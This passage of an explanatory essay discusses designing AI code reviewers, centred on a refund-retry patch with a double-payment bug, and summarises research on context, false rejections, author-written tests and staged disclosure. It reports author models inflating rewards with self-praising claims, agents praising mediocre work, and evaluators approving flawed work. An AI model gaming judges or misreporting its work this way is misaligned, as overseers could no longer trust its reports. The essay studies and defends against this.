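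The penalty for a self-praising sentence has to be larger than the reward the sentence adds. In the refund example, the claim adds 0.2, so including it would still raise the total reward after a deduction of 0.1. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) describe a veto that can cancel all of an answer's other rewards if it fails a critical criterion, such as one that detects attempts to exploit the scoring. They wrote that criterion after examining answers with suspiciously high rewards from early runs, and report that it made later training more stable. However, with a veto, a sound patch loses its whole reward if the detector wrongly flags an honest description as self-praise.

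### What newer systems do

More recent judges tend to require evidence for each point. For their final scores, Wang and colleagues used a different judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion, and they checked that the quotations appeared in the answer. A code reviewer could likewise be required to quote the line that prevents a double refund. However, a quotation proves only that the line exists, not that it works. A reviewer could quote `key = new_key()` without noticing that the line is inside the loop.

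*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses deterministic checks where it can, and for the remaining criteria shows the judge model only the context each one needs. For the rule against double payment, the judge would see the task text, the refund code and the provider module, but not the closing summary.

Two other methods deal with claims through the judge's instructions. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a judge assesses one aspect of an agent's behaviour at a time and must not guess whether the run succeeded overall. If it finds a violation, it must quote the offending action word for word. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) allows criteria for coding agents that count an unsupported claim as a flaw, with a severity from 1 to 5. A false "All tests pass" would then lower the score instead of raising it.

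Prithvi Rajasekaran, whom InfoQ (2026) describes as an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs, found that a reviewer can remain lenient even without the author's praise. In an engineering post for Anthropic, Rajasekaran reports that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator was easier to make sceptical than the agent that did the work, but it was still lenient at first. In early runs it found real problems, then argued that they didn't matter and approved the work.

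Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and revised the evaluator's instructions over several rounds. The evaluator also clicked through the running application as a user would, and a score below the threshold on any criterion meant failure. In one comparison, a single agent built a game maker whose games did not respond to the keyboard. The full system built one that worked, but it cost more than 20 times as much. The full system also had a planning agent and a longer specification, so the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution.

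### Deleting claims or telling the reviewer to distrust them

An instruction to distrust the author's claims is easier to add than a stripping program, and it leaves the whole account available. Wang and colleagues' second grading shows that it can have a large effect. But they regraded only flagged answers, which made up 1.7% of the better-behaved model's output, so that model's nearly unchanged score is weak evidence of how the instruction affects the grading of honest answers. They also applied the instruction after training, and a model trained against the stricter judge might have learned to make its claims less obviously.

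Instructions have worked less well elsewhere. A prompt against bias did not reduce the bias of the related judges in Li and colleagues' experiment on preference leakage, and Cheng and colleagues' models still did worse on most tasks after reading a draft that they knew was wrong. Instructions may have worked better for Wang and colleagues' judge because it only had to notice a missing derivation. A code reviewer told to distrust the claim "Refunds are now safe to retry" still has to work out what happens when a reply is lost.

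Moon and colleagues tried a different kind of instruction, asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging the Python programs. The results can be compared with deleting the claim, because the original programs had no comments and the verdicts on them show what deletion would achieve.

| Claim | Instruction | Faulty programs accepted | Sound programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct code" | Ordinary | 48.2% | 11.9% |
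| "Correct code" | Write test cases first | 37.0% | 28.1% |
| None | Ordinary | 36.5% | 20.3% |

With deletion, the judge caught about as many faulty programs as it did with the instruction, and it rejected fewer sound ones. The experiment used only one older judge, and the instruction was about tests rather than distrust, so the result doesn't show which works better for current reviewers. None of these experiments gives a reviewer the same patches once with the claims deleted and once with a warning about them.

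A team can run that comparison on patches with known bugs from its own code and on a set of sound patches. The AI reviews each patch in three fresh sessions, one with the original account, one with the stripped account, and one with the original account plus a warning. If the reviewer catches as many bugs with the warning as with the stripped account, and raises no more false alarms, the team doesn't need the stripping program. Until the team has such results, deletion is the safer default for summaries and descriptions, and a warning is useful for claims that remain in the code.

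### What stripping can break

Comments are the hardest part of the account to strip, as they are when hiding names, because they belong to the code and can affect tools. For example, a Python program can read its own docstrings while it runs. A reviewer also has to see a comment to find out that it is wrong. If the author model had written `# Safe: the provider ignores repeated refunds` above the loop, the comment would mislead later readers, since the provider ignores only repeated *keys*.

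One solution is to review such code twice. Before one session, a program blanks out the text of ordinary comments but keeps their lines. In the other session, the reviewer sees the comments and checks whether each agrees with the code. The second review adds to the cost, so a team may want to reserve this method for code such as payment processing.

A model that rewrites the account can introduce errors. If asked for a neutral version, it might turn "Each attempt gets a new key" into "Each refund gets its own key". The new sentence sounds almost the same, but it describes the correct design and hides the bug. The model in the suggested procedure therefore only labels sentences, and a program can then confirm that everything the reviewer receives appears word for word in the original. The model may still mislabel a sentence, but the team can find such mistakes by checking the stored original.

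The author model's specific doubts should also stay in the text. "I did not test what happens if the provider pays and the reply is lost" would lead a reviewer to the double refund. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that its rules penalised hedges and disclaimers along with self-praise, and that the model may therefore overstate its certainty. General modesty should be removed, because a remark such as "I'm new to coding" makes some judges reject correct code more often without pointing to any defect.

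Withholding the author's reasons will cause some false alarms in the initial list of findings. A reviewer that doesn't know why only timeouts trigger a retry may complain that the code gives up after other errors. The later session can drop that complaint once it sees in the provider module that a declined refund is final. But it could also wrongly dismiss a correct report of the double refund because the author wrote, "A timeout means the payment did not go through." The later session should treat that sentence as an assumption to check, and keep the finding unless the provider's code or documentation confirms the assumption.

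## How much the reviewer should see of the task, the diff and the code

The review package still contains the task text, the diff, the surrounding code and the test results after a program strips out the author's claims. Each helps the reviewer find different defects but also adds material the reviewer could misread.

### Which input reveals which defect

A reviewer who sees only the diff can catch local slips, such as a misspelt variable or a wrong comparison. To catch requirements that the author missed or misread, the reviewer also needs the task text, because code that does the wrong thing well looks fine without it. The surrounding code shows whether the change breaks callers, violates rules in other modules or duplicates an existing function. Running the code shows how it behaves, including where a library or an outside service works differently from its documentation.

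The table shows four bugs, each in its own version of the refund patch. Each column adds one input to those on its left. In the last row, the library's source code is not in the repository.

| Bug | Diff | Plus task text | Plus surrounding code | Plus execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last line says `paymnt.id` instead of `payment.id` | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| The loop makes five attempts instead of three | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible |
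| Every attempt gets a new key | Hidden | Suspicion only | Visible | Visible |
| The provider's library reports timeouts under another error name, so the code never retries | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |

Running the code adds to reading it but doesn't replace it. A test run exposes the misspelt name only if every attempt times out, because otherwise the program never reaches the last line.

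About half of the problems that reviewers raise are visible in the diff. In *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), engineers marked how much code a reviewer would need for each of 1,505 comments on 200 pull requests. The diff was enough for 754 comments, 518 required the whole file, and 233 required other files or the pull request's description. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) sorted 350 pull requests in a similar way and found the evidence in the changed lines for 66%, elsewhere in the same file for 21%, and possibly in other files for 12%. Both counts probably understate how many defects require wide context, because they include only problems that a human or AI reviewer had noticed.

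### Experiments that vary the input

Kumar had eight models review 100 of the pull requests with three inputs. The smallest was called "diff only" but also contained the title, a shortened description and another model's summary of the changes, about 2,000 tokens in all. The second added extracts from the surrounding code (2,200 tokens), and the third added outlines of the tests (2,500 tokens). An AI judge compared the models' comments with those of human reviewers. The final score rewarded matches and deducted points for invented defects.

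Every model scored lower with the largest input than with the smallest. As the input grew, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.190 to 0.135 and then to 0.122, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 0.181 to 0.132 and then to 0.118. The drop was steepest on pull requests whose problems depended on the rest of the file, where the extra code should have helped most. Sonnet's score on these fell from 0.22 to 0.10 when it received that code, while its score on problems visible in the diff barely changed.

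A difference of 500 tokens is too small for length to explain this. Kumar suggests that models can't distinguish changed lines from unchanged ones when both arrive in one stream of text. The way the benchmark's inputs were assembled could also explain the result. The surrounding code came from the version before the change, so the reviewer saw old and new versions of the same functions. The inputs also included the diffs of at most four files, although at least half of the pull requests in the full dataset changed six or more. The result is good evidence against giving a reviewer a fixed set of extracts, but it provides little evidence about a reviewer that looks up what it needs.

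Zhang and colleagues compared reviews without extra code, reviews with three automatically retrieved extracts, and reviews by agents that explored the repository. Every reviewer also saw the title and description. Automatic retrieval neither helped nor hurt much. Search by similarity of meaning changed no model's F1 by more than one point, and keyword search changed none by more than 0.7 points once the model names are corrected. The paper's keyword-search rows appear to carry the wrong names, because when recall is broken down by how much code each comment required, each model's breakdown adds up to the overall recall listed under a different model. As printed, those rows show keyword search lowering Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 from 14.5% to 10.0% and raising DeepSeek-V3.2's from 9.7% to 15.6%.

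The agents commented far less. Claude's precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, but its recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%. GPT-5.2's recall fell from 47.1% to 3.0%, with only a small gain in precision. The agents missed most of the problems visible in the diff, perhaps because they spent their effort on other files. They all ran in Claude Code, which may have disadvantaged other developers' models.

OpenAI had better results with exploration. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code. Human evaluators assessed its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than it did with the diff alone, and training it specifically for code review improved the results further. Because GPT-5 got repository access and code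 execution at the same time, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

GitHub announced a similar change in March 2026, in *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture*. Its reviewer gathers related code, references and the directory structure as it needs them. It also reads linked issues, which helps it catch code that looks reasonable by itself but doesn't meet the project's requirements. GitHub credits the redesign with an initial 8.1% increase in positive feedback. But the new reviewer also plans its work, records problems as it reads and remembers earlier reviews, so better context may account for only part of the increase. Developers' reactions to comments also don't measure the defects the reviewer missed.

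### Relevance or length

Relevance seems to matter more than length, at least for inputs of moderate size. In *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 52.2% with one retrieved file to 51.6% with five. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), extra context helped more when the model could report everything it found. Adding neighbouring code and similar past changes improved the score by 3.76 points when the model listed all the problems it found, but by only 1.16 points when it reported just the main one.

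The most direct test, in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), used text instead of code. AI judges looked for errors in answers based on source documents. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, they achieved 98% of the recall they had with the full source. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by two to five points. A plausible but wrong document of the same length as the source did more damage, raising false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. In code review, such a document could be an outdated copy of the provider module, or the module for a different payment provider with different rules about keys.

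For the refund patch, the reviewer needs the provider's rule about keys and the functions that call `refund`. It can find both with two searches. Agents that explore the repository can overlook local problems, so a team could run one review with only the task and the diff, and another in which the reviewer explores the repository. The first review costs little because its input is short.

### When reviewers reject correct code

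A reviewer with all the necessary information can still report faults that don't exist. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, March 2026) tested five models on whether they could tell if short Python functions met their written requirements. The models could not run the code. The test used more than 700 tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs benchmarks, and each task had a correct and a faulty solution. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no. The table shows the results on HumanEval.

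| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | Correct code rejected: with explanation | Correct code rejected: with explanation and fix | Faulty code accepted: verdict only | Faulty code accepted: with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
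| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

The longest prompt made every model stricter. With it, GPT-4o accepted four fewer faulty programs than with the shortest prompt but rejected 77 more correct ones. On MBPP, it rejected 87.9% of the correct programs.

The order of the steps may explain much of this. In the longest prompt, the verdict came first, so the explanation came too late to inform it. The other two steps applied only if the answer was no, which may have suggested to the models that the code was faulty. The models then justified their rejections with imaginary defects. Of 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections, 48% cited an error in the logic, often without an input that would trigger it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13% on a supposed boundary error, and 12% on a misreading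 of the task. Some explanations contradicted the verdict, and for GPT-4o, nearly all of these cases were rejections of code that its explanation described as correct.

Asking a reviewer to reason before giving its verdict can help. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), models reviewing hardware designs rejected many correct designs while missing few bugs. Of the changes tested, asking for the reasoning first brought the largest improvement. A code reviewer could similarly be required to name an input and the wrong result the code produces for it before giving its verdict.

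Some apparent false alarms are correct. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examines 27 cases in which Claude 5.5 models rejected patches counted as correct. In 18 of them, the reviewer had found a real defect that is also in the project's official fix. Only one rejection described a defect that does not occur. Jin and Chen also acknowledge that their reference solutions may follow only one of several valid readings of a task. They tested older models on short functions, so the rates in the table are poor estimates for current reviewers.

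How many false alarms a team should tolerate depends on the code. Trębacz and colleagues want a reviewer's comments to have the highest expected value, which they write as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct finding saves an hour, checking any finding takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15 minutes. A finding is then worth checking if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being correct. If it concerns a double refund that would take 20 hours to fix, a chance of about 2% is enough.

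Jin and Chen reduce false rejections by running the code. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter tests both versions. It withdraws the rejection if both pass and behave alike, or if only the original passes. On HumanEval, this lowered the average rate of false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3%, but four of the five models accepted slightly more faulty code. These figures overstate how well the filter would work on a real project, because it used the benchmark's own tests and a real project has no equivalent set.

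The filter could withdraw a correct rejection of the refund patch. Both the faulty patch and a corrected version with the key above the loop pass the author model's test, so the filter would treat the fix as unnecessary unless one of the extra tests it generates covers a lost reply.

### Tests from an interested party

The author model's test for the refund patch is based on the same wrong assumption as the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how well such tests catch bugs. They had five models write Python programs and kept faulty ones whose bugs were hard to trigger. Each model then wrote tests for its own faulty programs. A bug counted as caught only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

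Tests that the models wrote from the task text alone caught about 25% of the bugs, while tests written in the session that had produced the code caught about 14%. Seeing the code in a fresh session also lowered the rate, by 9 to 18 percentage points depending on the model. Models that saw both the code and the task did only 1.9 points better than those that saw just the code. Models given the code apparently relied on it to decide what the program should do.

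Tests that a model wrote from the task alone and tests it wrote after the code both ran more than 95% of the program's lines, so line coverage did not show which were weaker. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in the tests' expected results. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which a model mistakes faulty behaviour for intended behaviour and writes a test that requires it.

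A stronger author model may not solve this. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), the models that wrote the most useful tests for correct code also wrote the most misguided tests for buggy code (correlation 0.90). This may be because a model that reads code well also reproduces its faults accurately.

The reviewer should therefore give limited weight to passing tests written by the code's author. These tests show which cases the author considered, and a failure is informative, but they can pass even when the author has misunderstood a case. Better tests come from a separate model that writes them from the task text and the function's name and parameters before it sees the diff. For example, a model given the requirement "Never pay the same refund twice" might test what happens when the provider pays but its reply is lost. A model that had read the code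 might instead test whether the code retries.

Even these tests miss many bugs. The 25% applies to bugs the researchers chose for being hard to find. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models received a specification and inputs that triggered the faults.

Running code can also refute a false finding. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some of them told to find objections, all agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a decryption flaw. A single test showed that the flaw did not exist.

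### The user's words or the author's paraphrase

The reviewer should see the task as the user wrote it. If the author model restates the task, any misunderstanding it has carries over into the review. Suppose the user asked for refund retries that never pay a customer twice, but the code creates a new idempotency key for each attempt, which allows double payment. If the author model restates the task as "Retry timed-out refunds up to three times, with a new key for each attempt", the bug becomes a requirement. If it writes "Add retries to refunds", it omits the ban on double payment, so the bug looks like a design choice.

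The evidence for this comes from related tasks, not from a direct comparison in code review. Konstantinou and colleagues had models summarise the code before writing tests for it. The share of bugs these tests caught was 15.5 percentage points lower than for tests based on the task alone. Showing the models the code itself reduced it slightly less. On MBPP, even deliberately vague versions of the task led to better tests than the original task plus the code. An imperfect task description therefore seems more useful than a clear summary of faulty code.

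Even an accurate paraphrase can make judges less precise when they also have the original. When Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak asked judges to check summaries of news articles, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision gained from showing them the article. The judges may have treated differences from the reference as errors, although two good summaries can leave out different things.

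Some evidence points the other way. Kumar reports in *SWE-PRBench* that giving reviewers a summary of the changes, written by a separate model, reduced the number of defects they invented. Such a summary can help a reviewer navigate a large diff, as long as the reviewer still sees the task. In Song's experiment, reviewers in a fresh session scored lower when they also saw the original request, though the difference was not statistically significant.

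The user's words are often scattered across an issue, its comments and a chat. GitHub's reviewer can fetch information from issue trackers, documentation and incident tools, which may contain requirements that the pull request doesn't mention. A program can copy the user's chat messages in order, since a later message may change an earlier one. It should leave out the author model's replies, except where a message such as "yes, the second option" makes no sense without them. If an agent wrote the issue, the reviewer needs the request that led to it.

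Trębacz and colleagues note that checks during training can use extra information about the task, but a deployed reviewer often has to work with an incomplete specification and should avoid assuming too much about what the developer intended. For example, if the task doesn't say how many retries to allow, the reviewer can ask instead of rejecting the patch for making three.

### Staged disclosure

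The procedure for removing self-praise already withholds the author's reasons until the reviewer has listed its findings. Staged disclosure also records every verdict that changes after the reviewer sees those reasons.

The model for this comes from forensic science, where it is called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner describes a fingerprint from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. The procedure then limits changes to the description and requires a record of them, as *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory emphasized a linear approach more partly because it had mistakenly identified a man named Mayfield, an error in which circular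 reasoning played a role.

The review record should contain each finding, its evidence, whether the reviewer kept or withdrew it after reading the author's reasons, and the evidence for any change. A team can then check whether reading the reasons makes the reviewer more accurate or only makes it withdraw more findings. Suppose that on patches with known bugs, the reviewer first reports 40 real defects and 30 false alarms. After reading the reasons, it keeps 36 of the real defects and 12 of the false alarms. Precision rises from 57% to 75%, but the reviewer has withdrawn four real defects. If it had instead withdrawn half of each, precision would have stayed at 57% and 20 real defects would have been lost.

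How the reasons are presented can affect this outcome. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025), models answered multiple-choice questions and were then shown another model's answer. They were more likely to adopt it when it came as a user's reply in the same conversation than when they compared both answers side by side. They also adopted it more often when it came with detailed reasoning, even if the conclusion was wrong. This is another reason to hold the second stage in a new session, because the reviewer would be more inclined to give in if the author seemed to object in an ongoing conversation.

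There appears to be no published test of linear sequential unmasking with AI code reviewers. The closest experiment is in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), where AI judges scored answers to general questions with and without the names of the models that wrote them. The names made a negligible difference on factual questions and a significant one on politically sensitive topics. The paper proposes locking in each judge's scores before revealing the names, which prevents later changes but doesn't show whether a reviewer reaches better verdicts by seeing the author's reasons second.

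A team can test when, if ever, to show reviewers the author's reasons by using patches with known bugs and sound patches. One group of reviews includes the reasons from the start, a second adds them after the first verdict, and a third never includes them. Adding the reasons after the first verdict is worthwhile if it removes many of the third group's false alarms and few of its correct findings. If the first group does just as well as the second, the team can show everything at once and avoid the extra session.
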